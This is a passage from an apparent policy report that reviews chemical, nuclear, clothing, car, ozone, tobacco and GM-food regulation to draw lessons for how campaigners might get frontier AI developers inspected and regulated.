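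King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government and weighting each chemical by its toxicity. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of production, then measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. When the programme began, companies in it were dirtier than similar companies outside it, and they improved more slowly afterwards.

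The finding about slower improvement is the weaker of the two. It lost statistical significance when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, although that test had limited power because few companies joined or left during the period. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, and more confident that it did no good. Meanwhile, emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half, so the association could truthfully have advertised its members' progress. Only a comparison with non-members showed that the programme wasn't the cause.

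In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to separate the programme's effect from differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. They looked for influences that made a company more likely to join but didn't directly affect pollution at a given plant. For example, political pressure in New Jersey might give the chemical company Dow a reason to join, but it shouldn't directly change how Dow runs a plant in Louisiana. Any change in the Louisiana plant's pollution would then probably come from the programme.

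Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset between three and four years of that decline. The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, found increases of 7% to 9% in air pollution per employee, and only in some versions of the analysis. But neither the draft nor the later paper found that membership reduced pollution on average.

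#### Why poor performers join

A scheme without sanctions is most attractive to the companies it is supposed to reform. To use invented figures, suppose membership is worth $2 million a year to a clean company and $5 million to a dirty one, which benefits more from a respectable label because regulators and campaigners are more likely to go after it. Following the rules would cost the clean company $1 million a year and the dirty one $8 million. If nobody checks, both companies join, and the dirty one gains $5 million without changing anything. Once outsiders notice, the label is worth less to the clean company too.

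Now suppose that inspectors expel companies that cheat. The clean company still joins, but the dirty one stays out, because complying would cost $8 million and membership is worth only $5 million. Only clean companies now carry the label, but the dirty company's plants are as dirty as before. The dirty company will clean them up only if staying outside becomes more expensive. For instance, if insurance cost companies outside the scheme over $3 million more, the dirty company would do better to join and comply. The threat of expulsion is therefore only as strong as the benefits a company would lose by leaving.

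#### Accidents and outside certification

Responsible Care did much better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a much smaller estimate of 0.66 per 100 plants, but even that would save about $180 million a year.

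The same weak programme may have reduced accidents but not pollution because accidents do more harm to the company itself. An explosion wrecks the company's plant and can kill its workers, so managers want to learn how others prevent one. Routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If AI companies behave similarly, a voluntary scheme could help prevent model theft or stop AI agents from damaging a developer's own systems, but it would do less about dangers that mainly affect people outside the company.

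The obvious remedy was to have outsiders check the members, and the association required third-party certification from 2005. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article for the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King wrote that successful schemes often use such checks and that his work with Lenox had helped improve Responsible Care.

Later studies are discouraging. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions from 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, looked at 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents either.

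One likely reason is that auditors can only certify what a scheme requires. If a company chooses its own targets, an auditor can confirm that it has targets and follows its procedures, even if its emissions haven't fallen. Audits that mainly check whether an AI developer followed its own process would have the same weakness, and Google prefers this kind.

### Nuclear power: inspection with a regulator behind it

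In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission called for strict government rules and also told the industry to set and police its own standards. By December the companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes INPO's surprising success. The title refers to the risk that an accident at the worst plant could turn the public against all the companies.

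#### How INPO works

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico, studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for oil companies. According to the commission's 2011 report, 26 companies owned the 104 nuclear reactors in the United States, which were spread across 66 sites, and INPO inspected every site once every two years.

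An inspection team has about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest come from other companies' plants for that visit. They spend two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on the site and up to two more on the report. They watch how staff work and handle simulated emergencies, and INPO discourages them from just working through a checklist. INPO matches industry salaries, so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect.

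Each site receives a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president takes the 26 chief executives into a private room, without their staff, and reveals every grade. About 40% of sites get a 1, slightly more get a 2, and 10% to 15% get a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 means the plant must shut down, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. At a dinner afterwards, INPO names only the sites that got a 1. A former nuclear executive compared getting a 1 to winning an Academy Award.

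Besides avoiding embarrassment, plant owners have a financial reason to stay in INPO and earn good grades. They insure against damage and interruptions through a company that the industry owns jointly, and this insurer considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would probably lose its cover. No company had ever left. Higher premiums and the loss of cover correspond to the extra cost that makes a dirty company join and comply in the invented example above.

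#### Peach Bottom

INPO also needed the government. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters, arranged meetings and inspected again, but was not satisfied with the owner's response. Its concerns then prompted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, to order the plant to shut down. A panel assembled by INPO condemned the owner's plan for reopening, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

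According to the National Commission, this case established INPO's power within the industry, but peer pressure alone had failed for years, and the plant closed only after a body with legal authority ordered it to. King and Lenox quote Rees calling the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO usually keeps its findings confidential, but it tells the NRC about serious problems, so a company that ignores INPO's inspectors can expect government inspectors.

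#### Did it make plants safer?

American nuclear plants became much safer after INPO's creation. By 2011, the rate of radiation accidents had fallen to about a sixth of its 1980s level, and emergency shutdowns had become much rarer. It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because every company joined at about the same time, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC was inspecting the same plants.

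There is some evidence that following INPO's advice was also profitable. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) describes a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. As with chemical accidents, companies were being asked to prevent something that would also hurt them.

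The worst failure came to light in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Leaks had badly corroded the lid of the reactor vessel, a vital barrier against a release of radiation. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, called it the most serious safety issue in the industry since Three Mile Island. The corrosion had developed over several years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had stopped it. The NRC had even let the plant delay an inspection. Lochbaum (2016) notes in *Rapid Regulator Response* that the NRC announced a top rating for Davis-Besse on the day it reported the corrosion.

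INPO sent its report on Davis-Besse only to plant operators, and the public learned of it through a leak, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002). Confidentiality probably makes companies more candid with inspectors, but it also prevents outsiders from learning when inspectors miss something. An AI scheme could keep technical details secret and still publish each company's grade.

INPO is now having trouble recruiting newcomers. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers, though some of the others said they might join later. A former NRC official said that new companies haven't experienced INPO's benefits and tend to see it as more red tape. They also weren't running plants during the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The NRC, meanwhile, has planned to inspect plants less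 often, citing the industry's strong safety culture. Congress had a similar worry by 1991, when GAO examined whether the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own oversight. If INPO works partly because of the regulator, fewer NRC inspections could also weaken INPO.

#### The oil industry's alternative

Before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, American oil companies relied on the American Petroleum Institute for safety standards, although it was also their main lobbying group. Industry representatives told the national commission investigating the spill that the institute's standards had increasingly become the "lowest common denominator", which almost any company could meet. The government copied many of these standards into its own regulations. The institute also resisted a federal plan to require every company to have a full safety management system.

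From 2004 to 2009, the death rate among offshore workers was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. Differences in regulation and working culture probably explain more of this gap than any single standard does. But the conflict of interest is clear, and INPO avoids it. James Ellis, INPO's former head, lists a focus on nuclear safety "and nothing else" among the reasons it works. The standards body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed would need the same restriction, because developers already spend heavily to influence AI laws.

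### Clothing: from brand pressure to a binding contract

Clothing brands mostly don't own the factories that make their products, so to police themselves they have to police their suppliers. In the 1990s, activists campaigned against Nike, Reebok and Adidas over low pay in Indonesian factories. *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010) compared wages before and after the campaigns began and found large increases in real wages at the targeted factories.

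Their earlier article, *Improving the Conditions of Workers?* (2005), gives more detailed figures, based on the Indonesian government's survey of manufacturers. Between 1990 and 1996, unskilled workers' real wages rose 20% to 25% more at foreign-owned and exporting textile, shoe and clothing factories in the districts where campaigners concentrated than at similar factories elsewhere. Skilled workers' wages showed no similar effect. Because the campaigners had focused their complaints on the treatment of the lowest-paid workers, this makes it more likely that the campaigns caused the rise.

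The factories' owners bore some of the cost, as profits and investment fell and small plants became more likely to close. But *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (2004), the study's first version, found that hiring at the surviving plants made up for the lost jobs. Labour typically accounted for less than 5% of the price of a Nike shoe, so even a large wage rise was cheap for a brand with high margins and a reputation to protect. As with cage-free eggs, campaigners won because companies could afford what they asked for.

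For comparison, Indonesia's government more than doubled the real minimum wage in the same years, partly because the United States was threatening to withdraw trade privileges. This raised unskilled wages throughout manufacturing by roughly 25% to 35%, but Harrison and Scorse estimate that it also reduced unskilled employment by as much as 10 percentage points. Many companies ignored the minimum wage. In 1995 fewer than 40% of Indonesian-owned plants paid an average wage at or above the minimum, compared with 70% of foreign-owned ones.

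The law protected workers at factories campaigners had never heard of, while pressure on brands helped only workers who made famous products. This limitation matters less for AI because a handful of well-known companies do most frontier development. Cost is a more important difference, since delaying a model is far more expensive than raising factory wages.

#### After Rana Plaza

In April 2013 large cracks appeared in Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building in Bangladesh that housed several clothing factories. The bank and shops on the lower floors closed the next day, but thousands of garment workers still went in. The building collapsed and killed 1,134 people, according to the LSE.

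Brands formed two schemes in response. H&M, Primark and other mostly European companies signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with trade unions. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies created the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which they controlled themselves. The Accord was a legally binding contract, so if a brand broke it, the unions could take the brand to arbitration and ask a court to enforce the result. According to Anner's *Binding Power* (2018), the Accord also gave workers' representatives real power in running the scheme and obliged brands to stop buying from unsafe factories. Anner argues that these terms changed how brands behaved and gave factory owners a strong reason to make repairs.

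The Alliance's formal commitments were weaker than the Accord's, but both schemes inspected factories and oversaw repairs, according to NYU's *Five Years After Rana Plaza*. The report says foreign initiatives improved conditions in many factories but didn't solve every problem. The LSE also credits both schemes with independent inspections and robust enforcement of repair plans. *When Industrial Democracy meets Corporate Social Responsibility* (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017) concludes that company-led schemes can solve problems effectively in the short run, but that lasting oversight requires workers to be involved.

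In the first years, then, the binding contract may have made less difference to repairs than its supporters hoped. More than a thousand deaths had also embarrassed the Alliance's members, and critics could compare their scheme with the stricter one operating alongside it. A contract is most valuable later, when the public has lost interest and a company wants to withdraw. The promises AI companies made in September 2026 haven't reached that point yet.

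### How do AI developers compare?

The successful schemes worked mainly because one company's failure would hurt the others, outsiders inspected the companies, leaving or breaking the rules had serious consequences, and a regulator could step in. As of December 2026, frontier AI developers have the beginnings of some of these conditions, but a developer that left or broke the rules would face almost no consequences.

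#### Shared fate

Developers partly share a reputation, since the attack on Hugging Face alarmed people at several companies. But they also compete for the same customers, as the QuitGPT boycott showed, so a developer may gain from a competitor's small accident, although a large one could bring restrictions on everybody. King and Lenox point out that nuclear companies could help each other more easily because regulation had reduced competition between them.

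The timing is also worse for AI. Chemical and nuclear companies organised themselves after accidents that their industries survived. If the first major AI accident is the catastrophe that campaigners fear, it will be too late to learn from it. Campaigners may therefore have to rely on smaller incidents.

#### Outside inspection

METR's review of Anthropic is the closest thing to an INPO inspection so far, but it covered one company's argument about one kind of risk. Neither the promised embedded evaluators nor the White House accord will grade every frontier developer by the same standard and show the results to all their chief executives.

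AI companies would struggle to copy INPO's use of inspectors from rival companies, because an OpenAI researcher who inspected Anthropic would learn trade secrets. Elon Musk's suggestion that companies test each other's new models avoids some of this problem, since testers could use a model without seeing how the company built it. Permanent independent inspectors would be better for examining training and security. AI companies could afford them. INPO's whole budget for 2010 was $99 million, less than a day and a half of OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

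Campaigners should also ask for inspectors to measure results, such as whether an agent in training can get onto the internet or whether a hired team can steal the model's weights. Requiring companies to have a policy on these subjects would repeat the mistake of Responsible Care.

#### A cost for leaving

A company that abandoned the White House accord would lose some goodwill but keep its insurance, its customers and its right to train models. Campaigners could change this by asking insurers, cloud providers or large business customers to deal only with developers that pass an inspection. Insurers are the most promising of these because they would lose money if a careless developer caused damage, but they are unlikely to cover the largest catastrophes.

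Advocates could follow the model of the Bangladesh Accord and more directly demand that Anthropic and OpenAI sign contracts with an independent body. The contracts would guarantee evaluators access for a fixed number of years and let the body take a company to arbitration if it shuts them out. A contract between one developer and an inspector should also raise fewer antitrust problems than an agreement between rivals to slow down. The demand would be a good test of a promise already made, since a company that intends to keep the promise has little reason to refuse.

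#### A credible regulator

Self-policing without a regulator can fail badly, even in an industry with a lot to lose. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. During the 2008 financial crisis, the commission's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed".

The European Commission, which can order a model's withdrawal, is the nearest AI equivalent of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The US government has forced models off the market, but it has no published standards for doing so. An American inspector who found a dangerous model would therefore not know which agency had to act, or on what grounds.

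Pressure on companies to accept inspectors is therefore likely to achieve more in Europe, where a regulator can already act on their findings. In the United States, it can still secure access for inspectors and establish good practice, especially on problems that developers already want to solve. For dangers that mostly threaten other people, American campaigners have more to gain from a law that gives a named agency published standards and the power to stop a release. Without such a law, a company could ignore findings it disliked, as the owner of Peach Bottom did until the NRC intervened.

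## What happened when campaigners sought laws and treaties?

Campaigners have won binding rules on unsafe cars, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, tobacco and genetically modified food. In each case, companies first offered voluntary measures. Campaigners needed about three years to get European governments to block new genetically modified foods, while American tobacco companies delayed their biggest legal defeat for more than four decades.

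### Car safety

American carmakers long blamed accidents on drivers and roads, and paid for campaigns telling people to drive carefully. Ford was the one big carmaker that tried to sell safety, advertising a package of safety features in 1956, but it soon stopped. Weingroff (2021), in *A Moment in Time*, writes that the industry dropped safety from its sales pitches when Ford's 1956 model didn't sell. Ralph Nader, the lawyer who became the industry's best-known critic, disputed this. In a passage reproduced in the Federal Highway Administration's *The Changing Federal Role* (2024), he wrote that Ford's own figures showed that buyers liked the features, and that the company gave up after an internal struggle.

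Deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from 11.4 in 1940 to about 5.2 in the early 1960s, then rose to 5.7 in 1964. More than 49,000 Americans died on the roads in 1965. That March, Senator Abraham Ribicoff opened hearings on the government's role in traffic safety, with Nader as an unpaid consultant. In November Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which attacked the design of General Motors' Chevrolet Corvair and other cars.

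General Motors had hired private detectives to find something to discredit Nader. They questioned his friends and relatives about his politics and love life and found nothing damaging. When newspapers exposed the investigation in March 1966, the company's president had to apologise at a televised hearing, and the book became a bestseller. General Motors later paid $425,000 to settle Nader's lawsuit, and he promised to spend what remained after expenses on monitoring the company.

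President Lyndon Johnson sent a bill to Congress on 2 March, a week before General Motors admitted anything, so the scandal doesn't explain why there was a bill. It may explain why the final law was so strong. When Ribicoff's chief aide learned that two men had followed Nader into a Senate building, he told the senator, "I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed." The industry proposed that the government work through a commission of the states that carmakers had helped to promote. The Justice Department objected that this would let the industry decide when to introduce new safety devices, and the Senate rejected the proposal.

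The traffic safety bill passed the Senate by 76 votes to 0 and the House by 365 to 0, and President Johnson signed it in September 1966. That was less than 18 months after the hearings began and seven years after Nader's first article on the subject. According to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022), the law let officials set safety standards, inspect factories and fine companies. It also banned the sale of cars that did not meet the standards and required carmakers to tell owners about defects.

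Congress had taken a smaller step in 1964, when it required safety features in cars that the government bought. Nader complained that officials let company engineers comment on the standards until the text went to the printer, and that the final standards mostly matched what carmakers already offered. The purchasing agency had already had the authority to set such standards since 1949. AI campaigners could look for similar existing powers, since a government that buys AI models can demand safeguards without waiting for a new law.

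#### How many lives did the law save?

The Levin Center repeats a campaign group's estimate that the legal changes saved more than 3.5 million lives between 1966 and 2014. This is almost certainly too high, because the group appears to have credited the law with the whole fall in the death rate.

*Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), written for the US road safety agency, gives a more careful estimate. The death rate per mile for people in cars and light trucks fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012. Kahane calculates that safer vehicles alone cut the risk to 44% of its 1960 level, and that everything else, including better roads, better medicine and fewer young drivers, alone cut it to 43%, so the two contributed about equally. Together they cut the risk to 19% of its 1960 level (0.44 × 0.43 = 0.19).

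By this estimate, vehicle technology saved 613,501 lives. The law accounts for only some of them, because the figure includes features that carmakers added before they had to or without ever having to. The figure also depends on people wearing seat belts. By 1983, 17 years after the law, vehicle improvements had cut the risk by only 13%. Old cars took years to leave the roads, and many people didn't wear seat belts until states made them compulsory in the mid-1980s.

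The long-run trend is another reason for caution. The death rate fell by roughly 3.5% a year between 1940 and the early 1960s, before the law, and by about 3.1% a year between 1960 and 2012, on Kahane's slightly different measure. The law therefore didn't visibly speed up the decline, but it may have kept it going, because the death rate had begun to rise shortly before Congress acted.

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman went further and argued that the rules had produced no benefit, because people who felt safer drove more recklessly. He told Chicago Booth Review (2016) that a research assistant had compared actual deaths with an estimate of deaths without the rules and found no improvement. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also found some riskier driving, but concluded that the safety gains from engineering appeared to far outweigh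 it.

A complete offset looks unlikely for the drivers themselves. A driver's chance of dying is the chance of a crash multiplied by the chance that the crash is fatal. Early crash tests suggested that seat belts make a crash 45% less likely to kill, so belted drivers would have to crash about 82% more often to cancel that benefit (1 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 1.82). This calculation leaves out any pedestrians they hit.

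But Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, argue that studies based on crash records can't measure the benefit accurately, because those records omit every driver who avoided a crash. Cautious drivers are also more likely to wear belts, so some of the benefit attributed to belts comes from caution. The law probably saved a great many lives, but fewer than Kahane's total. AI developers might respond to safeguards by taking more risks, for instance by giving agents more freedom once a monitoring system is in place.

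### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Companies used CFCs in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. The largest producer, DuPont, promised to stop making them "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont also helped pay for research while urging politicians to delay regulation for two or three years. The promise didn't define credible research, so DuPont could decide when the condition applied. Frontier safety frameworks that don't specify what capability would stop development have the same fault.

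#### The aerosol ban

Spray cans were the easiest use of CFCs to give up. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a big maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in them, and other companies followed. Oregon banned CFC aerosols and New York required labels. Many customers had switched by 1978, when the US government banned most of the remaining uses in spray cans, four years after Molina and Rowland's paper.

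European governments refused to follow the American ban, which Maxwell and Briscoe report cost DuPont and other US producers an estimated 20% of the world market. By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had cancelled out the fall in CFC use. A country that acts alone can therefore lose market share for a gain that doesn't last, which is what AI executives fear will happen if only the United States slows down.

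The ban also removed the use that people knew best. By the time American regulators proposed wider limits in 1980, the public had largely lost interest, and DuPont helped to organise a trade association against the limits. DuPont then stopped funding its research into substitutes, because customers wouldn't pay more for them while CFCs remained legal. In 1985 British scientists found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, a far larger and faster loss than anyone had predicted. DuPont explained in 1986 that it had expected any loss to be gradual, which would have left time to study the problem first.

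#### Why DuPont changed sides

In September 1986 DuPont endorsed an international limit on CFC production. Its scientists had concluded that continued growth would cause serious ozone loss, and its managers expected strict American rules if the industry did nothing. The company could also make money from a limit. CFCs had become cheap and barely profitable, but DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors could make them. Customers would accept the higher price because the chemicals made up little of a refrigerator's cost. But DuPont needed governments to create the market by restricting CFCs, and it wanted assurance that a treaty would give European producers no advantage.

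Maxwell and Briscoe call this an alliance of "the green and the greedy". A company's hope of profiting from a rule doesn't make the rule bad, which matters when critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture. Legislators can also take back some of the profit, as Congress did by taxing the windfall that producers earned as CFCs became scarce.

Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 13 years after the first warning about CFCs. The Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* reports that 46 nations adopted the treaty, which aimed to halve CFC use by the end of the century. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within days, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Its chairman had ruled this out three weeks earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop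 Making Ozone Killers*.

DuPont had kept its 1975 promise, but only after a treaty had committed governments to deep cuts and the company could see that they would tighten the limits. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that the treaty has halted 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals.

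#### How the treaty dealt with outsiders

*Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023) identifies two problems for environmental treaties, which are how to get countries to join and how to stop those that don't from benefiting without contributing. The Montreal Protocol dealt with both by restricting trade in CFCs, and in products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. According to Brack, who studied the protocol's trade rules, a country outside the treaty could escape the restrictions by proving that it was keeping to the treaty's limits. Negotiators later disagreed about whether they had mainly wanted to attract more members or to stop companies from moving production abroad.

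Trade restrictions on non-members become more powerful as a treaty grows. Suppose a country would gain $100 million a year by staying out, but would lose $4 million a year in trade for each member. With 10 members, it would lose $40 million, so it would stay out. With more than 25, it would be better off joining, which would add to the pressure on countries still outside.

An AI treaty could restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to countries that refused to join. This might work on a country that depends on imports, but it would work less well on one that can make its own chips. China already faces American chip controls, so a treaty would have to include a further penalty for refusing or lift the existing controls in return for joining.

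### Tobacco

By the early 1950s several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. In January 1954 the leading American tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to fund research and cooperate with public health officials. Their internal documents later showed that they had used the research programme to cast doubt on evidence that many of their own scientists accepted.

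The first US federal law on smoking did little. After the Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packets and barred states from requiring a stronger one. AI companies now seek a similar trade, in which federal rules would pre-empt state ones. In 1969 cigarette companies offered to withdraw their television and radio advertising together if Congress protected them from antitrust law. Congress instead banned the advertising from January 1971. If AI developers want an antitrust exemption so that they can slow down together, legislators could likewise make the slowdown compulsory.

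The tobacco companies' biggest defeat came through the courts. Mississippi's attorney general sued them in 1994 to recover what the state had spent on treating smokers, and other states followed. Leaked documents strengthened the case. In 1997 the companies and the attorneys general agreed on a national deal that needed legislation, but the Senate bill to enact it failed in June 1998. That November, 44 years after the Frank Statement, 46 states settled with the companies without Congress. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising.

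Under the settlement, states also passed laws making companies that stayed out set aside money for every cigarette they sold, so they couldn't easily undercut the companies that had settled. The ozone treaty's trade restrictions served the same purpose. Legislators could similarly help a group of AI developers that accept costly safeguards by charging other developers about as much as the safeguards cost.

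The companies raised prices by 45 cents a packet almost immediately. The share of American high-school students who smoked fell from 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003. The settlement wasn't the only cause, because states were also raising tobacco taxes and paying for anti-smoking advertisements. Among adults, more of the decline came before the settlement. About 42% smoked in 1965, 24% in 1998 and about 12% in the early 2020s. Warnings, changing habits and local bans had therefore greatly reduced adult smoking before the states won.

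Members of the World Health Organization adopted an international treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, in 2003. More than 180 countries and other parties have joined. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

Tobacco is the most worrying of these cases for anyone who relies on companies' promises. Smoking kills slowly and one death at a time, so companies could dispute the cause for decades, and they had no safe product that would earn as much. AI developers face a similar temptation to delay, but several of their chief executives have already admitted the danger in public. Tobacco campaigners benefited greatly from seeing what companies had said privately, which suggests that whistleblower protection and the power to demand documents should rank high among the demands on governments.

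### Genetically modified food in Europe

Some food companies at first offered Europeans a choice. From 1996 the British supermarkets Sainsbury's and Safeway sold tomato purée made from genetically modified tomatoes. They labelled it clearly, priced it below ordinary purée, and sold plenty of it. But American exporters were shipping modified soya mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers couldn't tell which processed foods contained the modified kind.

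Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and other groups pressed supermarkets and governments at the same time over genetically modified food. Europeans distrusted official experts because they had just learned that "mad cow disease" could infect people, after British ministers had assured them that beef was safe. The frozen-food chain Iceland removed modified ingredients from its own products in 1998, and the biggest British supermarkets followed in 1999. That June, several European governments declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing modified food.

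European governments didn't need to pass a law to block new genetically modified crops, because nobody could sell one in the EU without approval. The governments withheld it, and the EU approved no new modified crops or foods from October 1998 until May 2004. Veto points that usually frustrate campaigners therefore worked in their favour. If Congress required approval before the release of an AI model, a deadlock over approval would delay the release instead of delaying regulation. This would give campaigners much more influence, but it could also delay safe models.

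The campaign had a large and lasting effect on what European farmers grow. They still plant almost no genetically modified crops except some maize, mainly in Spain and Portugal. It had less effect on what Europeans eat, because the EU kept importing large amounts of modified soya for animal feed, and sellers don't have to label meat and milk from animals that ate it. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay.

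The restrictions probably did little to make food safer. A 2010 European Commission review of more than 130 research projects concluded that modified crops were not inherently riskier than conventionally bred ones, and in 2016 the US National Academies found no evidence that they were more dangerous to eat. Environmental concerns had a better basis. British field trials found fewer weeds and insects among modified beet and oilseed rape, because of the weedkillers that farmers used on them. But fear of eating modified food did much to win the restrictions, and that fear also affected other countries. In 2002 Zambia's government refused American maize during a severe food shortage, citing doubts about its safety.

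Supporters of the restrictions can fairly reply that the evidence was thinner in 1999 and that waiting did well-fed Europeans little harm. AI campaigners can make the same argument about uncertainty, but it doesn't justify every restriction. They need to say which danger a proposed rule would reduce and what evidence would persuade them to drop it. Otherwise they could win a popular measure that makes no difference to the risk of catastrophe.

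### How closely do these cases resemble AI?

| | Cars | Ozone | Tobacco | Modified food | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | Four main US carmakers | Under six major producers | Four main US companies by 1998 | A few seed companies, many food sellers | A handful in the US, several in China |
| Visibility of harm | Very high | Low until the hole appeared | Clear in statistics, delayed by decades | None shown in people who ate it | Some incidents, no catastrophe yet |
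| Cost of compliance | Modest per car | Small for most users | Very high | Low for shops, high for seed companies | Low for reports, very high for delay |
| Substitutes | Safer cars | Other chemicals | None as profitable | Ordinary crops | Weaker models, for some uses |
| Foreign rivals | Had to meet US rules to sell there | Strong until the treaty | Not decisive in US market | American exporters | Chinese developers close behind |
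| Time available | Decades | Decades | Decades | No clear deadline | Unknown, perhaps very short |

The value of preparation doesn't depend much on the industry. Ribicoff had held hearings for a year before the General Motors scandal, and diplomats were already discussing ozone depletion when scientists found the ozone hole. AI campaigners who want a law after the next incident should therefore draft the text, identify the responsible agency and find supportive legislators beforehand.

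DuPont's change of position is a less useful precedent for AI. DuPont could sell a safer chemical in place of the old one, but a frontier developer that delays its next model has no equivalent substitute to sell. Campaigners and developers could still form similar alliances over cheaper measures, such as audits, especially if a careful developer expects audits to burden its rivals more than itself.

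A national law can work well when a product harms people in the country where it is sold. The American car law applied to imported cars, so foreign carmakers gained nothing by ignoring it. A national AI law could protect users from an unsafe chatbot wherever its developer is based, but not from a model that a foreign developer loses control of. That risk is closer to the ozone problem and needs an international agreement.

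The hardest difference to overcome is that AI campaigners may have less time. An AI law could take effect faster than the car law did, because developers replace their models every few months while drivers keep cars for years. But the political stage took years in all four cases, and none shows that it can go much faster. If dangerous models may arrive within a year or two, that strengthens the case for using existing government powers and pressing companies directly.

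These are also cases in which campaigners won, and famous victories are a misleading sample. Suppose 100 campaigns seek a law, 70 of them benefit from a scandal, and ten succeed, all of them after a scandal. Someone who studied only those ten would think that a scandal leads to victory, although 60 of the 70 campaigns that had one failed. The sample also makes winning look quicker than it is, because it leaves out campaigns that have gone 50 years without success.

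Treaties show the same bias. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes the work of the economist Scott Barrett, who contrasts the ozone treaty with the Paris climate agreement, which doesn't assure countries that others will do their part. Maxwell and Briscoe warned in 1997 that climate change would be harder to address than ozone depletion because a few industries would bear most of the costs.

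An American campaign for gun control had nearly everything that helped Nader. In December 2012 a gunman murdered 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Polls found that about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers, and senators from both parties had written a bill to extend the checks. The bill failed in the Senate in April 2013 with 54 votes, six short of the 60 it needed.

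## Do company promises help or hinder legislation?

Carmakers, CFC producers and tobacco companies all offered voluntary measures before governments bound them by law. Those offers may have held the laws back or made them easier to write. Ee and O'Brien asked in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* whether the promises that seven AI companies made to the White House in 2023 would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation".

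A company's promise can forestall a law, because fewer people will put money and political influence behind a bill if companies already seem to be dealing with the danger. But a promise can also help legislation by showing that a safeguard is workable and giving legislators a text to copy. The company that made the promise may also come to support the law, since it now bears a cost that its rivals don't.

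### Promising just enough

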